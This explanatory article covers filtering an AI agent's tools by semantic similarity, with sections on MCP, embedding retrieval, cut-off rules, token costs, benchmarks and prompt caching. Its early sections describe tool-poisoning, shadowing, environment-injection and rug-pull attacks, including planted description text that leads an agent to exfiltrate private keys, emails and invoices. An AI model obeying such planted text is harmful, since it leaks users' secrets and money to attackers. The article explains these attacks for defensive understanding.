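# Filtering an AI agent's tools by semantic similarity: cost, security and failure

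## Tools, tool descriptions and how they can be poisoned

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling other pieces of software, known as tools. It might search a database, send an email or edit a file, then choose its next step based on the result. The model chooses a tool based only on a short description of what the tool does, and many applications give the model the descriptions of every connected tool at once. With semantic filtering, a separate step first compares each description with the user's request and passes on only those closest to it in meaning. This lowers cost, and it also affects security because the model never sees some of the descriptions.

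### What the model receives

*How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, explains that the model only requests operations and never runs them. The model produces a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments, the developer's code carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model never receives the tool's code, so a tool with a false description looks the same to it as one with an accurate description.

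A tool description has three main parts, which Anthropic's *Define tools* lists as follows: a name, a plain-language account of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema of the inputs it accepts, which can include an explanation of each input. A weather tool might be named get_weather, have a one-sentence account saying that it gets the current weather in a given place, and require one input, a city. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools work, and advises writing at least three or four sentences for each tool. Its example of a poor description is, in full, "Gets the stock price for a ticker." The better version adds which stock exchanges the tool covers, which currency it returns, when to use it and what it will not provide.

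A good description is thus already full of guidance for the model, so an attacker's instruction does not look out of place there. The instruction's position adds to the problem, because Anthropic's software combines tool descriptions with the developer's own instructions to build the system prompt. These are the standing instructions at the start of the model's context, which is all the text the model has before it when it produces a response. OpenAI's models work in much the same way. OpenAI's *Function calling* adds that tool descriptions use up part of the limited context and that customers pay for them as input tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure text.

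### From the user's words to the executed call

Third-party tools commonly reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. By July 2026 developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, distinguishes three roles. The host is the application the user has open, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. A server is a program that offers tools. A client runs inside the host and manages the connection to one server, so a host with five servers runs five clients.

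Beretta, Carlock and Pease trace a single request in *MCP Tools*. A user wants a summary of all security alerts for a machine named web_test. The client has already obtained the server's tool descriptions by sending it a tools/list message. The host sends the user's request to the model, along with the name, description and parameters of each tool. The model responds with a call to a tool named get_alerts, with web_test as the argument. Some hosts then ask the user to approve the call. The client forwards the call to the server in a tools/call message. The server runs the function and returns a list of alerts, the host passes the list to the model, and the model writes the summary. In a longer task, the model keeps making calls, and each result is added to the context, until the model produces an answer.

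People often connect several servers at once. In a typical session, as Beretta and colleagues describe it, the host begins by loading the tool descriptions from all of them into the same context. Shen and colleagues write that the MCP specification requires a host to present every available tool to the model, but the specification's *Tools* page (Model Context Protocol, 2026) contains no such rule. It lets developers expose tools "through any interface pattern that suits their needs", so a host that shows the model only some of its tools still complies with the standard. According to the same page, tool names need to be unique only within one server. Two servers may therefore each offer a tool named "search", and the client is responsible for telling them apart, for example by adding the server's identifier to the name.

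### Why a description is a security matter

A language model receives instructions and information through the same channel, as text. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol acknowledge on its blog (2026) that models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably separate the user's instructions from an attacker's. Tool descriptions are part of that content, and strangers write many of them. Shen and colleagues point out that the protocol does not validate the descriptions. Users rarely see them, since most applications show only a tool's name and perhaps a short summary.

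The security company Invariant Labs named the resulting attack "tool poisoning" in April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes a demonstration tool that adds two numbers and has a third input, "sidenote". The tool's description began with an accurate line about addition, followed by a block of instructions marked as important. These instructed the agent to read the user's configuration file and private login key, pass their contents along as the sidenote, and keep the user occupied by explaining the mathematics of addition. When the researchers connected the tool to Cursor, the agent sent both files. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its confirmation window did not show the full input, and the key was hidden.

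A poisoned tool can do damage even if the agent never calls it. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and to a malicious server with another adding tool. The adding tool carried a hidden instruction to send all messages from the email tool to a certain address, supposedly to prevent a technical fault. The agent then sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. Beretta and colleagues give a financial version, in which the description of a tool that returns a daily inspirational quote instructs the agent to skim half a percent from every payment made with a different tool. Someone who reviewed only the payment tool would find nothing wrong with it. A log of the agent's calls wouldn't help much either, because only trusted tools appear in it.

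*TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit poisoning, which uses hidden instructions, from implicit poisoning, which uses misleading claims. In implicit poisoning, the attacker describes a tool as the best or most efficient of its type so that the model picks it over an honestly described competitor. Software that scans for suspicious commands finds none, and a reviewer would have to compare the description with the code to detect the exaggeration. Some attacks fall between the two kinds. In an example from *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2025), a weather tool's description includes an added request for relevant user context "for accuracy". The request sounds like ordinary technical guidance, but it encourages the model to hand over personal information that a weather lookup does not need.

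### Three routes of attack

Tool poisoning is one of three ways to get hostile text into an agent's context, and the defences differ for each.

The oldest route of attack is the user's prompt. An attacker types a message designed to override the developer's instructions, or persuades a user to paste one in.

In tool poisoning, the attacker has no contact with the victim's conversation. Ye and colleagues assume an attacker who publishes a tool on a public site and gets people to install it. The hostile text is then present whenever the host loads that tool's description, whatever the user asks for, and it is there before the model makes its first choice.

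Environment injection places hostile instructions in the data that a tool returns. Beretta and colleagues recount an example from Invariant Labs in which an attacker posts an issue, a public bug report or request, on a project on the code-hosting site GitHub. The issue contains instructions to publish everything the agent can find about the project's author. When a developer asks an agent to check the open issues, the agent fetches the text and then copies material from the developer's private projects into the public one. Checking the tool descriptions would not catch this attack, because they are all accurate and the hostile text enters only after a tool is called.

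### Descriptions that change after approval

A tool can become hostile after it has been approved, because its description sits on someone else's server and the owner can rewrite it. Security researchers call such a hostile rewrite a rug pull. Microsoft's incident response team describes a hypothetical case in which a finance team uses an agent to handle supplier invoices and adds an outside tool that checks bank details, with a manager's approval. Later, a developer pushes an update that keeps the tool's name and visible summary but adds hidden instructions to the description to gather the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary of them to the next check. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent gives a plausible answer and also sends the invoice summary to the server's operator. Each individual step is within the agent's permissions. Microsoft advises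 reviewing a changed description as strictly as a change to the system prompt.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, warns that a server the user already trusts can often change its capabilities without new approval. It cites a demonstration against WhatsApp in which a malicious server offered a harmless description at installation and replaced it with a hostile one after its second use. MCP provides for a notice when a server's tool list changes, but the server itself sends the notice, and the client normally responds by downloading the new list. Invariant Labs recommends that clients store a digital fingerprint of each description at approval and check the description against it before use.

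A fingerprint check would set off many alarms. *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, by the security firm PromptArmor, reports 1,127 rewritten tool descriptions across 2,517 ready-made connections between outside services and the Claude and ChatGPT apps from mid-May to the end of June 2026. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of such changes, does not present them as attacks. Vendors revise their products all the time, so a reviewer would have to pick out a hostile edit from the ordinary ones.

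### Irrelevant tools and injected tools

Most tools that an agent does not need at a given moment are harmless. If a user asks about an invoice, a weather tool in the context is irrelevant, but its description still uses tokens and gives the model another wrong tool to choose. OpenAI suggests a soft limit of fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn and offers a search function that lets the model load others when it needs them.

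An injected tool is one that an attacker has added to do harm, and it may or may not be relevant to the user's request. The daily-quote tool is irrelevant to a conversation about payments, but the poisoned adding tool appears to be what a user who wants a sum needs. Removing irrelevant tools will therefore remove some injected tools but not others.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Software that removes irrelevant tools automatically needs a numerical score for how close two texts are in meaning. Counting shared words is a poor measure. For example, "What do I owe the plumber?" and "Retrieve unpaid invoices" share no words, but the second describes a tool that would help answer the first.

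An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a neural network called an embedding model. Developers typically train the model on many pairs of texts that belong together, such as questions and their answers, and adjust it until paired texts produce similar lists and unrelated texts produce different ones. The lists usually contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. The position of the whole list relative to others matters more than any single number, which seldom means anything a person could name.

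With only two numbers per text, one can draw this on paper. Each text becomes an arrow from the origin to a point, and texts of similar meaning have arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. For embeddings a and b with n numbers each, the formula is:

cos θ = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists position by position and adds the products. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows, where the length ‖a‖ is the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ².

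Suppose a request has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and a tool description has (0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Each vector has length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so dividing by the product of the lengths gives a cosine similarity of 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. A second description at (0.8, −0.6) has a similarity to the request of 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, which corresponds to a right angle. The similarity ranges from 1, for vectors in the same direction, to −1, for vectors in opposite directions. Length has no effect on it. If the request's embedding were (6, 8), the dot product and the product of the lengths would both be ten times larger, and the similarity would still be 0.96.

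### The idea of the filter

A semantic filter makes this comparison before the model sees any tools from the catalogue, the set of all tools the agent could be given. The software embeds every tool description in advance. When a request comes in, it embeds the request, scores each description against it, and puts only the best matches into the context as a shortlist, using either a minimum score or a fixed number of places. In a conversation about payments, a tool for daily quotes would tend to score low and be left out, but the hidden sentence about payments in its description raises its score. The poisoned adding tool would probably score high whenever a user wants a sum, because its description really is about addition and the score reflects neither who wrote the text nor what the code does. The filter does not score the data that tools return.

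## How a request is matched to tool descriptions

Researchers were choosing tools by search before MCP because public collections of APIs, the interfaces programs use to call each other, had grown too large to fit in a model's context. *MCP-Zero* (Fei, Zheng and Feng, 2025) describes several of the early systems. Gorilla stored API documentation as embeddings and retrieved the entries closest to a request. Tool2Vec represented each tool by the average embedding of sample user requests for it, because users seldom describe a task in the language of technical documentation. AnyTool searched in stages, from a category to a tool to a single API. *Toolshed* (Lumer, Subbiah and colleagues) used a database of enhanced tool descriptions. RAG-MCP (2025) applied the method to MCP by comparing the request with the documentation of whole servers and giving the model every tool from the closest one. Most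 later systems compare the request with individual tools.

### Preparing the catalogue

The software first collects the tool descriptions. A gateway, a program that sits between applications and the models or tools they use, can do this in advance. The open-source gateway LiteLLM builds an index of all available tools when it starts, according to LiteLLM's *MCP Semantic Tool Filter*. WSO2's *Semantic Tool Filtering Policy* describes a filter in the company's API Manager product that instead reads the tools an application sends with each request.

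The developer then has to decide which part of each description to embed. WSO2's API Manager uses only the plain-language explanation of what the tool does. A separate search feature in LiteLLM, documented in *MCP Tool Search*, combines that explanation with the tool's name. The tool finder in *TheMCPCompany* (2025) embeds the whole specification, including the name, type and description of every parameter, and puts the service's name in front of each tool's name. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (Saha, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes SCOUT, which PayPal uses for more than 2,000 internal tools. SCOUT writes a short document for each tool that also describes the server it comes from. The server description helps when a user mentions a subject area rather than a particular operation.

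More text does not necessarily give better matches. In *Multi-Field Tool Retrieval*, Tang, Su and colleagues (2026) searched collections of tools using one part of the documentation at a time. The description of the tool's function worked best, followed by examples of its use. Parameters generally did poorly, which they attribute to a lack of context. A parameter called "id" or "limit" could belong to almost any tool. A weighted combination of all the parts did better than any single part.

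The wording of a tool's description also affects matching. Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Tool Attention Is All You Need*, embed a summary of at most about 60 tokens for each tool and recommend phrasing it as a user would phrase the task. "Search GitHub issues by label and assignee" is better than "Returns IssueList from GET /issues?labels=". They report that rewriting the summaries this way raised the F1 score by 8 points on their synthetic tasks. F1 combines the share of relevant tools the search finds with the share of its results that are relevant.

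The software often stores the embeddings in a vector database, which can find nearby ones quickly. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Milvus database with embeddings of 1,536 numbers. SCOUT also uses Milvus, with embeddings of 3,072 numbers.

These stored embeddings go out of date when a server's owner rewrites a description. SCOUT runs a regular job that looks for changed servers, fetches their descriptions again and writes the new embeddings before deleting the old ones, so searches keep working during the update. Until a tool's embedding is updated, its score reflects the old wording. If the host meanwhile fetches the current definition from the server, the model may receive text the filter has never scored.

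### Scoring the request

The filter has to embed the request with the same model it used for the tool descriptions, because embeddings from different models are not comparable. A developer who changes the model therefore has to embed every description again.

Developers also choose which text counts as the request. Sadani and Kumar use the user's current message and can add a running summary of the conversation. WSO2's *Semantic Tool Filtering policy*, the guide for the company's gateway product, gives the default as the last message in the conversation. In a longer task, that message may be the result of a tool call, such as an email or a web page that a stranger may have written. The filter would then choose tools by their similarity to that text.

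The score is usually the cosine similarity. *Semantic Tool Discovery* uses the dot product instead, which gives the same ranking if all the embeddings have length 1. For large catalogues, some systems, including SCOUT, use an approximate index, which skips most of the comparisons but can occasionally miss a close match.

### Three rules for cutting the list

The filter now has a score for each tool and needs a rule for where to stop. Let s(t) be the similarity between the request and tool t, and let r(t) be the tool's rank, where the highest-scoring tool has rank 1. Given a number of places k and a threshold θ, the three common rules define the shortlist L as follows:

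Top-k: L = { t : r(t) ≤ k }

Threshold: L = { t : s(t) ≥ θ }

Both together: L = { t : s(t) ≥ θ and r(t) ≤ k }

Suppose a shop assistant types "refund order 4417 and tell the customer" to an agent with six tools. The tools refund a payment, retrieve the shop's refund rules, send email, look up an order, copy notes between devices and give the weather. The filter selects at most three tools and has a score threshold of 0.30. The scores below are invented for illustration.

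| Tool | Invented score | Top-k (k = 3) | Threshold (θ = 0.30) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund_payment | 0.62 | admitted | admitted | admitted |
| refund_policy | 0.44 | admitted | admitted | admitted |
| send_email | 0.41 | admitted | admitted | admitted |
| get_order | 0.37 | cut | admitted | cut |
| sync_notes | 0.11 | cut | cut | cut |
| weather | 0.08 | cut | cut | cut |

The tool get_order passes the threshold but ranks fourth, so it misses the three-tool shortlist. The agent may well need it to find out how much the customer paid or which email address to use. The tool refund_policy makes the shortlist because its description is about refunds, although the request doesn't ask about the rules. If the developer raised k to 5, top-k alone would admit both get_order and sync_notes. Applying the threshold as well would exclude sync_notes, leaving the four tools that score above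 0.30.

Top-k and a threshold differ most when a request needs no tool. Suppose the assistant types "thanks, that's all" and the highest score is 0.12, another invented figure. Top-k still admits three tools because it takes the three highest scores, however low they are, while a threshold of 0.30 admits none. Top-k also admits irrelevant tools in one of WSO2's own examples. The request is about the weather forecast, but the catalogue has three tools and the limit is three, so the filter includes the tools for booking a venue and sending email.

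A threshold alone, by contrast, does not limit the length of the list. If a company connects forty similar email tools, all forty might pass the threshold for a request to send an email. Applying both rules keeps the list between zero and k tools, and either order produces the same list.

Finally, the software looks up the full definitions of the tools on the shortlist and puts them in the model's context. These definitions can differ from the texts it used for scoring. Tang and colleagues use a language model to rewrite the documentation for retrieval, but recommend giving the agent the original because rewriting can introduce false details about the tool. LiteLLM's filter adds a note to each response with the number of tools before and after filtering, such as "10->3", and the names of the tools it kept, so a developer can check whether it removed a tool the agent needed.

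### Tool Attention

Sadani and Kumar's design, Tool Attention, uses both rules and adds a third condition. Each tool can have preconditions, such as the user being logged in with permission to edit a project, or the agent having already run a search. Before each turn, the software finds the tools that reach the threshold and meet their preconditions, then takes the k highest-scoring ones. In symbols, where C is the set of tools whose preconditions hold:

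L = the k highest-scoring tools in { t : s(t) ≥ θ and t ∈ C }

The order of the steps does matter here. If refund_policy had a precondition that did not hold, the software would remove the tool before picking the top three, and get_order would move up to third. If the software checked preconditions after picking the top three, only two tools would be left. SCOUT likewise limits its database search to the permitted servers instead of removing tools from the results afterwards. Unlike similarity, preconditions depend on facts about the session, such as whether the user has logged in, so rewording a request or a description does not affect them.

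Tool Attention always keeps a short summary of every tool in the context, but loads full definitions only for the tools on the shortlist. If the model calls any other tool, the software rejects the call and returns a list of the available tools.

The model therefore still reads a short summary of every tool, including those the filter rejected. Any hostile wording that survives in a summary is still in the context. Sadani and Kumar write that a poisoned description never reaches the model if it does not match the request, but this is true only of the full definition. They tested the design in a simulation with 120 tools and did not run live agents.

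### Keyword and hybrid scoring

Tools can also be scored by keyword, which is what LiteLLM's search feature does unless the developer turns on embeddings. It splits the query into words and counts how many of them appear in each tool's name and description. A search for "exchange" finds a tool that gets foreign exchange rates, but a search for "FX" does not.

BM25, a standard formula in search engines, scores shared words in a more refined way. It gives more weight to words that appear in fewer of the texts. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score, and a match counts for less in a longer text. In the refund example, get_order would score well because its description almost certainly contains "order". If the description of send_email read "Send an email to a specific recipient", it would score zero because it shares no words with the request.

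Hybrid scoring combines keyword search with embeddings. Saha and colleagues chose it for SCOUT because BM25, a keyword-ranking method, reliably finds exact names such as "create_pull_request", while embeddings can match a paraphrase such as "open a new GitHub PR". In one test, they searched PayPal's tool catalogue with a request to send a Slack message to a channel. PayPal uses Microsoft Teams, and no tool description in the catalogue contains the word "Slack". The embedding search still found the Teams messaging tool, which came first in the results.

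BM25 scores and cosine similarities are on different scales, so adding them together would make little sense. SCOUT combines the rankings instead, using a method called reciprocal rank fusion. Each tool receives points from each list according to its position:

points(t) = 1 / (60 + rank in the BM25 list) + 1 / (60 + rank in the embedding list)

A tool scores nothing for a list it is missing from. A tool that ranks 2nd by BM25 and 10th by embeddings scores 1/62 + 1/70, or about 0.0304. A tool that ranks 1st in one list and is missing from the other scores 1/61, or about 0.0164, so the tool with moderate support from both methods ranks well ahead. This works only if the lists are long enough. When SCOUT needs five tools, it takes fifteen candidates from each method. If it took only five, the first tool would drop out of the embedding list and its score would fall to about 0.0161, just behind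 the second tool.

These points depend only on rank, so they do not show whether a tool is a good match or merely the best of a poor set. A threshold of 0.30 would be meaningless, since no tool can get more than about 0.033. SCOUT returns the top results and sets no minimum similarity.

Tang and colleagues' results suggest that keyword matching can find relevant tools about as well as embeddings do. Tang and colleagues merged five collections of tools and compared each request with the tools' unaltered documentation. On average, BM25, a keyword method, put 49% of a request's relevant tools in the top ten. Six general-purpose embedding models averaged between 42% and 52%, and three of them did worse than BM25. The choice of embedding model can therefore matter more than the choice between embeddings and keywords.

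### Searches that the model runs itself

The filters from LiteLLM, WSO2 and Sadani and Kumar run before the model sees the request. Other systems give the model a search tool so it can look for other tools when it needs them. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* describes one version, in which the developer marks most tools for deferred loading. Anthropic's servers still receive every definition with each request, but they keep the deferred ones out of the model's context. The model starts with the search tool and any unmarked tools, and Anthropic recommends leaving the three to five most used tools unmarked. When the model needs another tool, it writes a search query, and the servers add the full definitions of the matching tools, up to five by default. Those tools remain available for the rest of the conversation.

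One of Anthropic's two built-in search methods uses BM25, and the other uses regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. The pattern ".*weather.*" matches any text that contains "weather". Neither method uses embeddings. Both search the names and descriptions of tools and of their parameters. Developers who want semantic search can write their own search tool that returns the names of matching tools. OpenAI's search function works in a similar way with GPT-5.4 and later models. OpenAI's *Tool search* explains that newly found tools go at the end of the context, which leaves the earlier text unchanged and lets the servers reuse work they have already done on it.

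SCOUT works this way too. An agent connected to it sees only two tools, one that searches the catalogue and one that runs whatever the search finds.

A filter that runs before the model compares the user's own words with the tool descriptions once. "Refund order 4417 and tell the customer" contains at least two tasks, but a single embedding represents both. A model with a search tool can split the request into separate searches. It might search for a way to look up an order, and get_order would then probably rank first instead of fourth, as it did in the combined search. In an example from Fei and colleagues, a user asks an agent to debug a file. The agent has to read the file, edit the code and run it, but the user's request mentions none of those steps. They also argue that a model's description of what it needs is closer to the language of tool documentation than a user's request is.

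In MCP-Zero, the system that Fei and colleagues built, the model writes a request with two parts, one describing the server it needs and one describing the operation. The software compares the first part with server descriptions to narrow the field, then compares the second with the tools on the chosen servers. It ranks each tool by this formula:

score = (server similarity × tool similarity) × the larger of the two

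The last factor favours a tool with one very strong match. For example, similarities of 0.9 and 0.4 have the same product as 0.6 and 0.6, which is 0.36, but after the final multiplication the first pair scores 0.324 and the second 0.216.

Letting the model search for tools adds at least one step, and the model has to realise that a useful tool might exist. To prompt it to search, Saha and colleagues label SCOUT's search tool "REQUIRED FIRST STEP" and list the subjects it covers. Anthropic suggests telling the model in the system prompt which kinds of tools it can search for. Another drawback is that the search terms can reflect anything the model has read, including data from earlier tool calls, whereas that data doesn't affect a filter that embeds only the user's message.

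A developer can use both approaches. LiteLLM recommends its filter for ordinary chat applications that don't connect to MCP directly, and its search feature for agents built around MCP.

### Settings in current software

The vLLM Semantic Router is an open-source program that processes requests on their way to a model. Its *Semantic Tool Selection* describes a filter that combines top-k with a threshold, and the example configuration allows at most three tools, each with a similarity of at least 0.80. In the current documentation, *Tool Selection* describes one mode that adds tools from a stored catalogue and another that filters the tools the application has sent. Version 0.3, released in June 2026, changed the layout of the configuration file, so developers may need to convert older settings (vLLM, 2026).

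The table compares these settings with those of the other systems.

| System | Who starts the search | Scoring | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, filter | software, before the model | embeddings | default 10 tools and threshold 0.3; documented example 5 tools and 0.3 |
| Sadani and Kumar, Tool Attention | software, before the model | embeddings | 10 tools and threshold 0.28 in the main test |
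| vLLM Semantic Router | software, before the model | embeddings | current examples: 5 tools when adding, threshold 0.55 when filtering |
| WSO2, gateway | software, before the model | embeddings | either 5 tools or threshold 0.7 by default |
| LiteLLM, search | model | keywords, or embeddings if enabled | default 5 tools and threshold 0.0, which applies only to embeddings |
| Saha and colleagues, SCOUT | model | BM25 and embeddings | default 5 tools, adjustable from 1 to 20 |
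| *TheMCPCompany* | model | embeddings | default 5 tools |
| Anthropic | model | BM25 or regular expressions | default 5 tools |

LiteLLM's filter is off by default. Once turned on, it passes on up to ten tools unless the developer changes the limit, which is five in the documented example. WSO2 lets developers filter by rank or by a similarity threshold, and rank is the default. In an example in its API Manager guide, the limit is two tools. The user asks for a weather forecast, a conference room, a caterer and an email to an assistant, but the filter passes on only the weather and room-booking tools.

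Tang and colleagues point out that scoring methods use very different scales, so a threshold that works for one may be too high or too low for another. A threshold of 0.7 with one method is not necessarily stricter than 0.3 with another.

The systems also differ in what they do when the scoring step fails, for example because the embedding service is down. LiteLLM's filter passes every tool to the model. SCOUT switches to BM25 alone, and if its index is missing, it too passes every tool. LiteLLM's search feature, with embeddings turned on, returns an error. Passing every tool keeps the agent working, but it gives the model all the tools the filter would have removed.

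## What the filter saves in tokens, time and wrong choices

A language model keeps no state between calls, so the host sends the whole context, including tool descriptions, with every call. If an agent has 100 tools whose descriptions take 400 tokens each, every call carries 40,000 tokens of tool descriptions. A shortlist of five tools reduces that to 2,000, or 95% less. Over ten calls, it saves 380,000 tokens.

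If all tool descriptions are equally long, the filter saves a fraction 1 − k/n of their tokens, where k is the number of tools on the shortlist and n is the number in the catalogue. Keeping five tools out of ten saves only half.

Real tool descriptions vary widely in length. Anthropic's November 2025 post *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* lists five common servers whose 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens. GitHub's 35 tools average roughly 740 tokens each and Slack's 11 tools roughly 1,900. Arcade, a company that runs tools for AI agents, has shorter descriptions, which average about 215 tokens. But its catalogue has some 8,200 tools, and in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026) put the total at 1.76 million tokens, too many for any model they evaluated.

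The saving is smaller as a share of everything the model reads. If the conversation in the first example has reached 30,000 tokens, the filter cuts the total from 70,000 to 32,000, or by 54%. OpenAI found a similar reduction when it launched tool search with GPT-5.4. On 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers connected, the model used 47% fewer total tokens with no loss of accuracy, according to VentureBeat.

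### What the filter costs to run

When a filter runs before the model, it must embed the request and search the stored embeddings. In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models*, these two steps together took about 90 milliseconds. The request is usually short, so embedding it takes little compute compared with processing the thousands of tokens the filter removes. Ranking the tools can be a small part of the total delay. In Arcade's system, it takes a median of 131 milliseconds, but Partee and colleagues report 1.4 seconds for the complete search call.

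A search that the model runs itself uses more tokens, because it usually adds a turn and the host has to send the conversation again. With a 30,000-token conversation, one extra turn cancels most of the saving from leaving 95 tools out of a single turn. The search tool and the definitions it finds also add tokens, about 500 and 3,000 respectively in Anthropic's 2025 example. Anthropic does not charge for the search itself, but bills the definitions it loads as ordinary input.

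The token saving also depends on how the developer organises the tools. When a developer defers a single function in OpenAI's system, the model still receives its name and description from the start, so the saving comes mostly from the function's parameters. OpenAI recommends grouping functions because the model then receives only the group's name and description until it searches.

### A published saving of 99.6%

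*Semantic Tool Discovery* reports a much larger saving than this arithmetic would suggest. Its test had 121 tools on five servers, and the filter reportedly cut tool-related tokens by 99.6%. The figure was the same whether the filter kept one, two, three, five or ten tools. The paper defines the saving as follows:

saving = 1 − (tokens with the filter / tokens with every tool)

If the numerator counts the descriptions the model receives, these results can't all be right. If all 121 descriptions were the same length, sending one would use 0.8% of the tokens and sending ten would use 8.3%, a saving of 91.7%. Differences in length are unlikely to explain the gap. For the saving to round to 99.6% with both one tool and ten, the nine extra tools would together have to make up less than 0.1% of the catalogue's tokens, whereas nine average tools make up 7.4%.

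The results for single servers have the same problem. One server, for time and weather, has only ten tools, so keeping ten should save nothing compared with listing that server in full, but the reported saving is 99.2%. If the comparison is with all 121 tools, the definitions of those ten would have to be about a tenth of the average length to give that figure. *Semantic Tool Discovery* attributes the differences between servers to the length of their tool definitions but gives no raw token counts, so it is unclear which tokens it counts after filtering. If that count left out the selected definitions, it would explain a saving that never changes.

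The filter probably saved a lot of tokens. If all tool definitions were the same length, keeping three tools would save 97.5% of the tokens spent on them, and those three included at least one relevant tool for 97.1% of requests.

### GatewayBench

*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) has the best measurements of how these effects grow with the size of the tool catalogue. It compares seven gateways. Four (AgentCore, Agentgateway, LiteLLM and Lunar) give the model every tool, and the other three (Enkrypt, Strata and Bifrost) give it a few tools for finding the rest. Every gateway ran with default settings, which leave LiteLLM's semantic filter off, so the benchmark does not test a filter that runs before the model. Strata's search is semantic, but the model has to start it.

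The agents worked on 150 ordinary tasks in customer relations, finance and travel, and a program judged their success from the final state of the simulated environment. Zheng and colleagues then repeated the tasks with 500, 1,000 and 1,500 irrelevant tools added. They drew these from a pool of 11,118 real tools on 251 servers, after using a language model to remove any server whose subject overlapped with the task. The added tools kept their real descriptions but returned an error when called. Each task ran once per setting. The two kinds of gateway also differed on a separate set of tasks that tested attacks.

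The table gives the averages for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the stronger of the two models tested.

| | Every tool listed, none added | Every tool listed, 1,500 added | Tools on demand, none added | Tools on demand, 1,500 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per turn | 8,300 | 233,300 | 9,100 | 12,600 |
| Time per task | 20.8 s | 64.1 s | 30.1 s | 38.7 s |
| Tasks completed | 87.2% | 83.3% | 85.1% | 85.6% |

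Gateways that list every tool used about 150 more tokens per turn for each tool added. Searching on demand was slower and used slightly more tokens when no tools were added, but it became faster somewhere between 500 and 1,000 added tools. Among the on-demand gateways, an average tool call took about 0.2 seconds with Strata and 0.1 with Bifrost. With Enkrypt it took 2.6 seconds, rising to 5.4 as the catalogue grew, because Enkrypt returns long listings of servers and tools.

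The results on task success are much less clear than those on tokens. Each task counts for two-thirds of a percentage point, and a second run might well have moved the scores by a few points. The fall in task success from 87.2% to 83.3% came entirely from two gateways, Lunar (89.3% to 78.0%) and LiteLLM (87.3% to 82.7%). AgentCore's score did not change, and Agentgateway's rose slightly.

The weaker model, GPT-5.1, did much worse when it had to find its own tools. With every tool listed, it completed 75.3% of tasks, and this fell to 65.3% when 1,500 tools were added. With tools on demand, it completed only 47.5%, which fell to 42.0%. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 often skipped the search and called tools it had made up. Bifrost requires the model to write Python code, and GPT-5.1 often made line-break errors that stopped the code from running. In a different agent program, OpenClaw,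 GPT-5.1 completed 71.8% of tasks with tools on demand and no added tools, still well below the 86.7% it completed with every tool listed.

A filter that runs before the model should prevent skipped searches, since the model doesn't need to search. This is worth testing directly, particularly for companies that use small, cheap models.

Offering a search tool alongside the full list of tools had almost no benefit. AgentCore does this by default, which leaves every tool description in the model's context, and the agents used the search in 31 of 5,400 runs.

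### Whether a shorter list prevents wrong choices

Anthropic reported in its November 2025 post that tool search reduced the context at the start of a task from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. It called this an 85% reduction, although those figures give 89%. The evidence that fewer tools lead to better choices comes largely from older models. In the company's internal tests with large tool libraries, accuracy rose by 25 points for Claude Opus 4, from 49% to 74%, but by only 8.6 points for the newer Claude Opus 4.5, from 79.5% to 88.1%.

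Anthropic still says that Claude gets worse at choosing the right tool when it has more than 30 to 50 tools. GPT-5.4 showed no such limit on GatewayBench, where it averaged 87.2% both with no added tools and with 500. The type of tool may explain the difference. Zheng and colleagues removed anything that resembled the task, whereas Anthropic says that confusing similar tools, such as notification-send-user and notification-send-channel, is among the most common failures. A semantic filter would probably not help much with that pair, because their descriptions are likely to be close in meaning and a request that retrieves one will tend to retrieve the other.

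*Semantic Tool Discovery* also concludes that a short list improves the model's choices, but its evidence is the accuracy of the search. It reports no comparison of the model's choices with and without the filter.

### Prompt caching

The token counts so far don't translate directly into price, because providers charge much less for text they have processed recently. This discount comes from prompt caching. When a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token, and the provider can store them. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the provider reuses the stored results up to the first difference between the two requests and charges the lower rate for that part.

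According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, tools come first in the prompt, followed by the system prompt and the conversation, and any change to a tool's name, description or parameters invalidates the entire cache. OpenAI also places tools before the developer's instructions and the conversation. A filter that changes the tool list therefore makes the provider reprocess everything after the change at full price.

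Suppose an ordinary input token costs one unit and a cached token costs a tenth of that. The agent has the same 100 tools and a 30,000-token conversation. The table compares three ways of supplying the tools. For simplicity, it omits the new text in each turn and the charge for storing text in the cache.

| Tool list | Cached tokens per turn | Full-price tokens per turn | Cost at one-tenth price | Cost at one-fortieth price |
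|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 tools, unchanged | 70,000 | 0 | 7,000 | 1,750 |
| Five tools, changed every turn | 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Five tools, fixed for the session | 32,000 | 0 | 3,200 | 800 |

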